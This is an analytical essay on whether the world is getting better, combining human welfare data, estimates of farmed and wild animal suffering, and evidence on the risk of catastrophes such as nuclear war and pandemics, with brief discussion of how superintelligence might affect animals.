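The data support the claim that human lives have improved over the long run. Since 1950, life expectancy has risen by 27 years, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from a majority to a tenth. Child deaths and hunger are far lower than they were a generation ago. Poverty has fallen since 1990 whichever poverty line is used, and no plausible correction of the surveys would reverse these trends.

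The claim is only partly true of the last five to ten years. Life expectancy and hunger are improving again after the pandemic years, and life evaluations have risen in most countries, but child mortality is falling much more slowly than before, extreme poverty has stopped falling, and political freedom has declined. A 2026 paper by Mahler and three colleagues at the World Bank is titled *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*. Even if that is right, the world is still making progress, but people who expect the years of an AI pause to bring improvements like those of the early 2000s are assuming a faster pace than the recent one.

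Whether human lives now go well enough depends on the standard of comparison. Life is better than in the past by nearly every measure except political freedom, which has declined recently. It is still far worse than it could be, since most of the 4.9 million young children who die each year would survive with care that already exists. The comparison with non-existence depends on the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither better nor worse than not existing. If the neutral point is 2, the average human life is clearly better than non-existence. If it is 5, the average human life is only just better, and the average life in India is worse.

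More data would narrow some of these gaps but could not settle whether six or seven billion tolerable lives make up for several hundred million wretched ones. The measures also leave out animals and disasters that have not happened yet.

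## Adding animals to the account

A judgment about the whole world, unlike one about human life, has to include every being that can be well or badly off. If chickens and fish are sentient, meaning they have experiences that feel good or bad to them, they count too, and they far outnumber people.

80,000 Hours' *Is the world getting better or worse?* (2023), an article for people choosing a career, calls the answer to its title question "really unclear" because it depends on judgements such as how much animals matter. The author's best guess is that factory farming alone makes the world worse than it has ever been. Someone who gives animals no weight can keep the conclusions about human welfare unchanged. For everyone else, the status quo premise could be false of the world as a whole even if it is true of humanity.

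### How many animals there are and how they live

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive, according to FAO data compiled in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. Most were chickens. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. The number of cows and pigs killed per person has levelled off, so birds account for most of the growth. These figures exclude animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes.

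Most farm animals live in what Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* calls "dismal conditions". Pigs spend their lives in cramped pens, and dairy farmers take calves from their mothers. Farmers castrate many animals without anaesthetic and cut off part of chickens' beaks to stop them injuring each other. Many chickens never have room to turn around.

Fish farms killed about 133 billion fish in 2022, according to Fishcount, a project that estimates how many fish people kill. The range is wide, from 86 to 181 billion, because governments record fish by weight. Fishcount's older *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimated 73 to 180 billion for 2015. The number killed grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or die in icy water without being stunned first. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and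 funders, estimates that 223 billion farmed fish are alive at any time.

Farmed crustaceans are even more numerous. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* estimates that 310 to 950 billion were killed in 2022, mostly shrimps and prawns. Production by weight rose by about a third in five years. Farmers cut off the eyestalks of breeding females to make them produce more eggs. *Shrimp production* (Romero Waldhorn and Autric, 2022) estimates that 230 billion shrimps are alive on farms at any time, and that fishing kills 25 trillion wild shrimps a year.

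Insect farming is small but could overtake all of these. Rethink Priorities estimates that farms killed 472 billion black soldier fly larvae and mealworms in a recent year, and forecasts 4.9 trillion for 2033. Workers keep the insects in trays for several weeks, then freeze, cook, shred or suffocate them, according to Vox's *Humans are on pace to slaughter 6 trillion animals per year by 2033*. The forecast is shaky because companies that had received 37% of the industry's investment have failed or are struggling, according to Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*. Its median projection is still that 293 billion insects will be alive on farms in 2030.

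Only order-of-magnitude estimates are available for wild animals. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives 100 to 400 billion birds, up to a trillion mammals and at least 10 trillion fish, figures its author calls amateur estimates. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines counts from about 500 sites and estimates that the soil contains about 10 billion billion arthropods, or more than a billion per person. Nearly all of them are mites and springtails.

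### How to build a total

A total for the world's welfare requires three numbers for each kind of animal:

1. How many are alive at any time. The number killed in a year would be misleading, because a shed that holds 1,000 chickens and is full again every few weeks sends several thousand birds to slaughter each year but never contains more than 1,000.
2. Their average welfare, on a scale from −1 for the worst that kind of animal can feel to +1 for the best, with 0 as the neutral point.
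3. A weight for how strongly that kind of animal can feel, compared with a human.

Multiplying the three gives each kind's contribution, and adding the contributions gives the total. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* illustrates the method with hens. If a hen's weight is 0.1 and moving her out of a cage raises her welfare from −0.5 to −0.25, the gain is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, so keeping 40 hens out of cages for a year does as much good as one extra year of healthy human life.

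The weight is the hardest of the three to estimate. Nobody can measure how much pain a chicken feels, so Rethink Priorities used an indirect method. The researchers started from theories about why feelings evolved, such as that they help an animal learn or let it compare options that have nothing else in common. If such theories are right, animals with more complex ways of representing the world, making decisions and responding emotionally may also have more intense feelings. The team then searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 90 such traits in 11 farmed species. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward and switch to something else.

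The researchers combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a range of values for each species. They partly adjusted for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than humans, because their eyes can follow a faster flicker. They then reduced each value to allow for the chance that the species feels nothing. The result is the species' "welfare range", the distance between its best and worst possible feelings as a fraction of the same distance in humans.

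| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

The high value for chickens is over 400 times the low one, and Rethink Priorities calls all of these numbers placeholders. Bees, at 0.071, score higher than salmon. The researchers find this implausible but left it because they knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. They also warn against reading 0.332 as "one person equals three chickens", because the number compares how strongly a chicken and a human can feel at a given moment, and humans live far longer.

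### The sum with two sets of weights

The calculation below uses two sets of weights. The full weights are the medians from Rethink Priorities, with the salmon value applied to all fish. Rethink Priorities did not study cattle and sheep, so they get the chicken value. The reduced weights are a tenth of the full weights for vertebrates and a hundredth for invertebrates.

The reduced weights would suit someone who thinks welfare consists of more than feelings and who doubts that animals feel much. Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, the view that only feelings matter for welfare, and estimates that rejecting it might cut the animal weights by about two-thirds. It also sees no good argument for putting the chance of sentience below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates. Multiplying the remaining third by 30% leaves a tenth of the original weight for those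 four animals. The cut for invertebrates is rougher, because their median weights already include some doubt about whether these animals feel anything.

There were 27.2 billion chickens in 2023, including 8.4 billion laying hens, according to FAO data cited by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*. The figures for pigs, cattle and sheep are older and come from Thornton (2019). The welfare levels for animals are guesses. For humans, +0.5 is close to what the average life evaluation of 5.65 implies if the neutral point is 2. A billion people at the top of the scale would contribute +1.

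| | Alive (billions) | Average welfare | Full weight | Contribution | Reduced weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.2 | +0.5 | 1 | +4.10 | 1 | +4.10 |
| Chickens | 27.2 | −0.5 | 0.332 | −4.52 | 0.0332 | −0.45 |
| Pigs | 1 | −0.4 | 0.515 | −0.21 | 0.0515 | −0.02 |
| Cattle and sheep | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.332 | −0.17 | 0.0332 | −0.02 |
| Farmed fish | 222.6 | −0.4 | 0.056 | −4.99 | 0.0056 | −0.50 |
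| Farmed shrimps | 230 | −0.4 | 0.031 | −2.85 | 0.00031 | −0.03 |
| Farmed insects | 38.2 | −0.2 | 0.013 | −0.10 | 0.00013 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **−8.7** | | **+3.1** |

With the full weights, chickens alone more than cancel the good in human lives, and the total would be −4.6 even if every person on Earth lived at +1. With the reduced weights, all farmed animals together cancel only a quarter of that good. Rejecting hedonism but otherwise accepting the full weights gives a total of about −0.2, which is too close to zero to draw a conclusion from.

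The positive total depends heavily on the human neutral point. If that point is 5 instead of 2, average human welfare is only +0.13, and the total with the reduced weights falls from +3.1 to just above zero.

### Why the total may be falling

Some people who do this sum conclude that the world's total welfare is negative and getting worse. In 1961 there were about 3.1 billion people and about 4 billion farmed chickens. People outnumbered every kind of farmed animal except chickens, and fish farming was tiny. If human welfare averaged +0.4, people contributed about +1.2 and chickens, with the full weight, about −0.7. Other livestock were too few to make the total negative. Since then human lives have improved and the population has more than doubled, but the number of chickens has grown almost sevenfold, and farmed fish and shrimps now number in the hundreds of billions.

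Rethink Priorities' forecasts for 2033 would continue this trend, with 15% more broiler chickens alive at any time than in 2023, 16% more fish, 73% more shrimps and about eleven times as many insects. If all chickens increase at the rate for broilers, and welfare levels and the numbers of other livestock stay the same, the animal side of the sum worsens by about 4.5 with the full weights, while 8% growth in the human population adds only 0.3. With the reduced weights, the animal side worsens by about 0.2 and the total rises slightly. The disputed weights therefore affect whether the total rises or falls, as well as how high it is.

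Assuming that welfare per animal stays constant may make the trend look better than it is. Rethink Priorities points out that agricultural forecasts show more slaughter, with little change in farmland and less pasture in many regions, which suggests more crowding. Welfare reforms could instead improve animals' lives, and a large enough improvement per animal would outweigh the growth in numbers.

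### Doubts about sentience and about adding across species

A single sum of medians doesn't show how much the total depends on whether the smallest animals feel anything. Farmed shrimps contribute nothing at the 5th percentile and −106 at the 95th, which is about 26 times the size of humanity's contribution and has the opposite sign. Using the expected value, which averages all possibilities in proportion to their likelihood, would also give shrimps a higher weight than the median, because a small chance of a very large value raises an average. A total that depends on such a small chance is a poor basis for judging how the world is going, though it may be a good reason to learn more about shrimps.

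The method may overstate the weights in another way. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Evidence is scarcest for emotional traits, which matter most here. The researchers accept that their estimates are probably too high for this reason. They also say that they counted missing data against the animals, which should have made the estimates too low, but it is unclear how far the two errors cancel.

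One can also question whether welfare should be added across species at all. Many people would deny that any number of mildly uncomfortable shrimps could outweigh one tortured child, but adding welfare implies that enough of them would. Others hold that human welfare counts for more than an equal amount of animal welfare. Rethink Priorities considers that view very hard to defend, but few people live as though it were false. Anyone who rejects adding across species also can't use the sum to show that the present is good. They could still say that one species is flourishing and tens of billions of birds are miserable, and that neither fact cancels the other.

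Critics suspect that most researchers who study this question already cared about animals, and that sceptics would have arrived at smaller weights. They may well be right, but most sceptics eat meat, which gives them an interest in that result. An estimate produced jointly by both groups would be more credible than either side's current numbers.

### Whether wild lives are bad

The sum so far excludes wild animals, which could outweigh everything in it. Suppose a mite or springtail has one billionth of a human's capacity to feel. The 10 billion billion in the soil would then contribute −5 if their average welfare is −0.5, which is more than enough to cancel all the good in human lives, but would add 5 to the total if it is +0.5.

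In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Ng (1995) proposed a science of animal welfare in nature and argued that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment there. He based this partly on the number of animals that die young. In a stable population, each pair of parents has on average two offspring that survive to breed, so if a fish lays a million eggs, nearly all of her young must die early. Ng presumed that an animal that dies before it can mate has probably suffered more than it has enjoyed.

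Ng also argued that feelings take energy, so natural selection should favour animals that feel no more than they need to. Success has to feel better than failure by some margin to motivate an animal. Since failure is far more common than success in nature, he concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment.

That does not follow, and Ng has since accepted that the argument can go either way. The result depends on how steeply the resources a feeling requires rise with its intensity, which nobody knows. If 99 animals fail for every one that succeeds, the way to create the margin with the fewest resources is to make the rare success feel very good and each failure only slightly bad. If the resources rise with the square of intensity, the success feels 99 times as good as each failure feels bad, so total enjoyment equals total suffering. If they rise with the cube, total suffering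 is about ten times total enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, total enjoyment is 99 times total suffering.

The philosopher Oscar Horta reaches the same pessimistic conclusion from evidence about how animals live. Browning and Veit's *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) divides the case made by Horta and others into three parts: wild animals die horribly; they suffer a great deal from hunger, disease, parasites and fear; and most species produce huge numbers of young that soon die.

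Browning and Veit reply that most predators kill quickly, because prey that is still alive may escape. An attack may also hurt less than it appears to. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling dreamy in a lion's jaws, and rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, an effect that is reversed by a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers. Even a terrible death is usually short. If an animal lives for five years at an average of +0.1 and then spends 15 minutes dying at −1, the good in its life outweighs its death by more than 17,000 to one.

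Browning and Veit object that accounts of animals' daily lives list the sources of suffering but rarely the pleasures. A hungry animal feels bad, for example, but then enjoys eating. Prey animals change where they feed when predators are around, but this may show caution rather than constant terror, since chronic stress damages the body.

These replies are most convincing for animals like deer and crows. A newly hatched fish that starves within days has little time for pleasures that could make up for its death, and animals like this vastly outnumber deer. How bad their deaths are depends on whether they can feel anything at that age, and many die as eggs. Browning and Veit claim only that intuition can't settle whether wild lives are good and that biologists have hardly begun to measure wild animals' welfare. Present evidence doesn't justify a confident verdict either way on the whole living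 world. The evidence about factory farms is much better, because people can observe the animals and know what they are doing to them.

### What superintelligence might do to animals

Suppose that the full weights are right and the present is a disaster for animals. This is a reason to build superintelligence quickly only if AI is likely to treat animals better than people do. We can't assume that almost any change would be an improvement, because their situation could still get much worse.

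Ng hoped that scientific, economic and moral progress would eventually improve animals' lives, and a superintelligence might speed up all three. It could make animal-free meat cheaper than farmed meat, or work out which species can suffer and how to prevent their suffering. It could also design farms that hold more animals at lower cost. Solving AI misalignment would not be enough to protect animals, because an AI that faithfully did what its owners wanted would serve people who mostly want cheap meat.

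*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) starts from the concern that superintelligence will probably strongly affect the welfare of farmed and wild animals, while AI developers pay the subject little attention. According to the paper, animal suffering will probably dominate the moral value of the far future if people or machines spread animal life to other planets and digital minds can't suffer. The researchers train language models on artificially generated documents that link being a helpful assistant with compassion for animals. They also released a 26-question test of how models reason about animal welfare. This work supports changing how developers train AI, but gives no reason to build superintelligence sooner.

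With the full weights, farmed animals contribute about −12.8 to the sum. If superintelligence would either end animal farming or double it, it improves these animals' prospects only if the chance of ending farming is above 50%. If the bad outcome is instead ten times as much farming as today, perhaps spread over several planets, that chance has to be above 90%.

Delay has advantages and disadvantages for animals too. If superintelligence would end factory farming, every year of delay means another year of farming at the present scale or larger. But delay gives people time to pass welfare laws, develop alternatives to farmed meat and change what AI systems learn about animals. These changes could matter a great deal if superintelligence makes the habits of its time permanent.

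Counting animals also changes the assessment of human extinction. Extinction would end factory farming but leave wild animals alive, unless whatever killed the people killed them too. With the full weights, a world without people or farms scores higher for this one year than the present world. Even for someone who accepts the sum, that does not make extinction an improvement, because people might end factory farming themselves, and no other species could help wild animals if their lives turn out to be bad.

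## Adding the risk of catastrophe

The sums for people and animals cover ordinary years, so they would be the same whether nuclear war was impossible or was likely but had not started yet. The trajectory claim could be true if nuclear war was impossible but false if it was likely.

If the background risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone is also 0.1% a year, there is an even chance that nearly 700 years would pass without one, and welfare could improve in every one of those years. But the chance of surviving any given century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this matters for how much a long future is worth.

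A 0.1% chance each year of losing all 8.2 billion people amounts to about 8 million expected deaths a year. About 62 million people die each year of ordinary causes, so on the person-affecting view this risk adds about 13% to the yearly death toll. It adds somewhat more if one counts lost years of life, because a catastrophe would kill the young along with the old. Someone with that view can reasonably regard illness and ageing as the larger problem. On the impersonal view, the 8 million expected deaths exclude most of the loss.

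### Deaths from COVID-19 and war

COVID-19 was the deadliest sudden disaster of recent decades. Statisticians measure its toll by estimating how many people would have died if earlier trends had continued, and subtracting that from the number who did die. WHO puts these excess deaths at 22.1 million from 2020 to 2023, compared with the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19. The gap includes deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths of patients with other illnesses whom overloaded hospitals could not treat. The total relies partly on modelling, because WHO received information about the cause of only about a third of the world's deaths in 2023.

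At its peak, the pandemic wiped out nearly a decade of progress in life expectancy. By 2023 excess deaths had fallen from 10.4 million a year to 3.3 million, and life expectancy was only slightly below its 2019 level. A comparison of only 2019 and 2023 would show little sign of the pandemic.

War deaths are a much smaller part of the total. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), which compiles deaths from news reports and other sources, found that organized violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. That is more than three times the 75,600 that *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reported for 2019, but only about 0.4% of all deaths in 2025. At the 2025 rate, organized violence would take ninety years to kill as many people as COVID-19 did.

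*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) divides the 2025 total into about 153,000 deaths in fighting that involved at least one state, 76,500 deaths in direct attacks on civilians by armed groups or governments, and 14,500 deaths in fights between groups such as drug cartels. Attacks on civilians had killed 14,200 people the year before. Without that increase, which came mostly from Sudan, the 2025 total would have been slightly lower than the 2024 total of 187,000 reported in Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026).

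These counts are provisional. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put the deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000, and later evidence has already raised that figure by 17%. The totals also vary widely from year to year, because one or two wars can change the world total by half. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, an earlier edition of the count by Davies, Engström and colleagues, reported a fall from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023.

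The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. The rise is less alarming than it sounds, because a conflict counts if it kills at least 25 people in a year (Our World in Data, *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region*, 2026). The clash between India and Pakistan therefore counts the same as the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. But India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so a short clash between them may add a good deal to the risk of a far larger war, even though it adds very little to the year's deaths.

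### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord reviewed the science and history of each risk and then gave his own judgement of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His figure for all risks together is 1 in 6, of which misaligned AI makes up the largest part, at 1 in 10. The main risks other than AI are these:

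| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

If these risks are independent, they combine to about 8.7% over the century, or a little over 0.09% a year, so the 0.1% in the opening example is close to what Ord believed. Nearly three-fifths of the total comes from the last two rows, which have the least evidence. The "other" row covers dangers such as lasting tyranny, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

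The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in 1954, helps explain why Ord includes unforeseen risks. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Physicists had earlier concluded, correctly, that such a bomb could not set fire to the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that they were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

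Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The combined risk over the century would be about 3% if all of them were three times too high, and about 25% if all were three times too low. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, doubts that anyone can be that precise, and thinks the estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. He was also surprised that Ord put the risk from other environmental damage, including overpopulation and species loss, as high as the risk from nuclear war. Aird admits he has no real argument for a lower number, and it is hard to see what would count as one. The table is best treated as a well-informed person's opinion.

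### How the risks have changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024 that reassessed the main risks, Ord thought that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. First, many of the direst predictions assume very high emissions, and the world is now on course for something between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios. Second, climate scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range used to be 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. It is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C. The mildest outcomes have also become less likely, but most of the existential risk came from the extreme ones.

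This is good news only about the very worst cases. Warming that doesn't threaten human extinction can still cause a great deal of suffering. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, one reader thought "mixed" was a better summary, partly because of the recent run of unprecedented heat.

Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen. In the book he had called a war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable". Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Russia and the United States made threats and raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, could not be extended beyond February 2026. The number of warheads in the world had been falling since 1986, but Ord expected it to start rising. Meanwhile the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, left the field.

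Ord kept his nuclear estimate down to 1 in 1,000 partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reassurance. Even without extinction, a war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the governments fighting it would have strong motives to develop worse weapons.

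His verdict on pandemics was less clear. Scientists produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. Cheap genetic sequencing of waste water might detect a new germ before anyone falls ill, and better ventilation and ultraviolet light could stop it from spreading indoors. But British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointing. Some laboratories also continue to make germs deadlier or more infectious in order to study them, even though credible investigations are split about evenly on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

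None of this seems to have changed Ord's estimate of the total risk. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still put it at one in six.

### Experts and trained forecasters disagree

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a more systematic method, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2022. The institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. Over four months, the participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. The institute rewarded both accuracy and reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

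According to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people survived. These totals include the risk from AI.

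The full report by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gives separate estimates for each cause. The median expert put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster at 0.01%. Their medians for extinction from nuclear war were 0.55% and 0.07%. Added together and averaged over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' figures for these two causes come to about 0.02% a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.001%. Ord's figures for the same causes come to about 0.03% a year. The 0.1% in the opening example is therefore near the high end, and it depends on including dangers that the forecasters did not estimate separately.

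The groups were much closer on large disasters short of extinction. The experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. Even the lower figure means a risk of about 0.05% a year. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so the expected toll is more than 400,000 deaths a year. Yearly statistics leave out this expected toll, which is well above the number of people killed by all organized violence in 2025.

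Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the organizers had hoped discussion would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but for most risks it did not. There are plausible reasons to doubt both groups' estimates. Many experts chose their field because they were already worried about it, which would make their estimates too high. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Events with a 0.01% chance almost never happen in such questions, so nobody can learn to distinguish them from events with a 1% chance.

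The institute later checked the 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well. This gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term numbers, and even if one group had done better, that would have been weak evidence for its long-term numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data on smaller events, such as terrorist attacks, are mostly an unreliable guide to the extremes that matter for existential risk.

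In a newer survey by the institute on smaller epidemics, biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reach certain capabilities in biology, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 6% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher one. AI systems far short of superintelligence could cause this increase. A pause only on developing superintelligence would leave this part of the background risk in place, and it might grow as existing systems spread.

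### Has war declined?

If humanity were outgrowing war, the recent increase in deaths could be a temporary setback and the danger of a great-power war would be shrinking. Steven Pinker made the best-known case for this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that nearly every kind of violence has become rarer over the centuries, as states grew stronger, trade expanded and people came to sympathize with more of humanity. He also pointed out that the great powers had not fought each other since the middle of the twentieth century.

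The death rate in war fits his account. HumanProgress' *Battle death rate is declining* reports that battle deaths peaked at 23 per 100,000 people in 1953 and had fallen by about 95% by 2016. The 153,000 deaths in state conflicts in 2025 come to about 1.9 per 100,000, which is higher than the 2016 rate but only a twelfth of the 1953 rate.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) that a few decades of low death rates prove very little, because wars vary so much in size. Adult heights cluster around the average, so a sample of a hundred people gives a good idea of how tall the next one will be. But war deaths have a heavy tail, meaning the very largest wars are rare but account for much of the total.

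Imagine a century with 100 wars, in which the deadliest kills 10 million people, the second deadliest a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on. The average war kills about 164,000 people, and the deadliest accounts for 61% of all the deaths. If that war happens not to break out, the other 99 kill an average of only 64,000. Historians would see a much more peaceful century, although the danger had been the same.

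Cirillo and Taleb applied this reasoning to wars of the last 2,000 years. They estimated that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the recorded average, and they found no trend in the intervals between the largest wars. Wars on the scale of the world wars are so rare that seventy years without one is not surprising. But the early records are poor. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that even a catalogue beginning in 1400 is incomplete, especially for the distant past and outside Europe. Cirillo and Taleb allowed for errors in the reports, but such corrections cannot recover wars that were never recorded.

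Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in 2012. He replied that he had described a real decline and tried to explain it, without promising that it would continue, and that his book discusses the heavy tail at length. This is a fair defence of the book as history, but the trajectory claim needs a reason to think that a very large war has become less likely, and his reply doesn't offer one.

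In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as a process whose underlying risk never changes. The long peace since 1945 fits that model well enough, and it would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before anyone could rule out luck as the explanation. By this method, the record is too short to show whether the risk has changed. HumanProgress cites a 2018 analysis by two Norwegian mathematicians who used a different method and found signs of a change around the Vietnam War.

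In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller criticized the use of deaths per head of population to measure how warlike the world is, because population growth can lower that figure without leaders becoming any more reluctant to fight. He separated how readily countries use force against each other, given their opportunities to do so, from how deadly a war becomes once it has started. The rate at which countries used force, given those opportunities, did not fall until the Cold War ended, when it fell sharply. He found no decline over two centuries in how far wars escalate.

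Braumoeller's second result is more worrying for the future, because it implies that any new war between major states could still become enormous. His first result was somewhat reassuring in 2019, but is less so now that the number of conflicts between states has reached a record high. The deaths since then are also what one would expect from a heavy-tailed distribution. Rustad calculates that there were more battle deaths in the last five years than in the twenty years before 2021, so someone in 2020 who extrapolated from two fairly calm decades could have badly underestimated the deaths in the next five years.

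The death rate has fallen since the 1950s, but there is much weaker evidence that the chance of a catastrophic war has also fallen. Someone who relies on the long peace to defend the trajectory claim needs to explain why that peace should last. The most obvious explanation is fear of nuclear retaliation. But if that fear has kept the peace, the weapons that make great-power war rare would also make it far deadlier.

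### Why past survival is weak evidence

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Nielsen finds this impressive but thinks people who consider the threat over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation". One can judge how reassuring the record is by calculating how likely 81 years without a nuclear attack would be at different levels of risk, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
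|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, 81 years without nuclear use rule out only yearly rates above about 3.6%. The record is therefore compatible with a rate just below that, which would make nuclear use in the next century nearly certain. It also gives little reason to prefer a rate of 0.1% or one of 0.01%, since both make 81 years without use very likely. These rates are for any use of a nuclear weapon, and most such uses would not threaten humanity's survival.

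Near misses are some further evidence. Nielsen names two officers who may each have prevented a full-scale nuclear war. Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. If each incident had a one in four chance of ending in nuclear war, a figure chosen for illustration, these two alone would imply a rate of about 0.6% a year. Nobody knows the real odds, and the fact that a person stopped the launch both times is also some evidence that the safeguards work.

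The record is far more informative about natural disasters, because it is far longer. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for about 200,000 years. Dividing 3 by 200,000 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 on the yearly risk of natural extinction, or 0.15% per century. This limit does not apply to weapons and germs that people have only recently learned to make. It is also less reliable for natural pandemics, since air travel now spreads diseases faster and medicine is better at fighting them.

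Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Observers can exist only where no earlier catastrophe wiped them out or prevented them from evolving, so the disasters in their past are a biased sample that leaves out the most destructive ones. The three call this missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

Suppose that over some period a giant asteroid hits each of 500 planets out of 1,000. Intelligent life appears on every planet that escapes, but on only one in ten of those hit. Observers then exist on 550 planets, 50 of which have had an impact. If they pooled their planets' histories to estimate the risk, they would get 9%, when the true figure is 50%. If life could never follow an impact, they would find no impacts, however common impacts were.

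Let P be the true chance of the disaster and Q the chance that observers exist after it. Assume that observers always exist if the disaster doesn't happen. The share of observers with the disaster in their past is then PQ / (1 − P + PQ), which approaches zero as Q does, for any P below 1. If a disaster would leave no observers, its absence from our past therefore seems to provide no information about how likely it was.

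In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the missing histories bias estimates of risk in this way. A firing squad illustrates the objection. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because his survival is much more likely if they did, even though he could never have observed the other outcome. Human survival is likewise more likely if the risk has been low, so it is evidence of low risk even though nobody could have observed extinction.

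This objection seems right if one treats humanity's survival as something that might not have happened. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that, with enough planets, someone was bound to survive on one of them, even if the risk was high on all. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, and the two sides rely on different answers.

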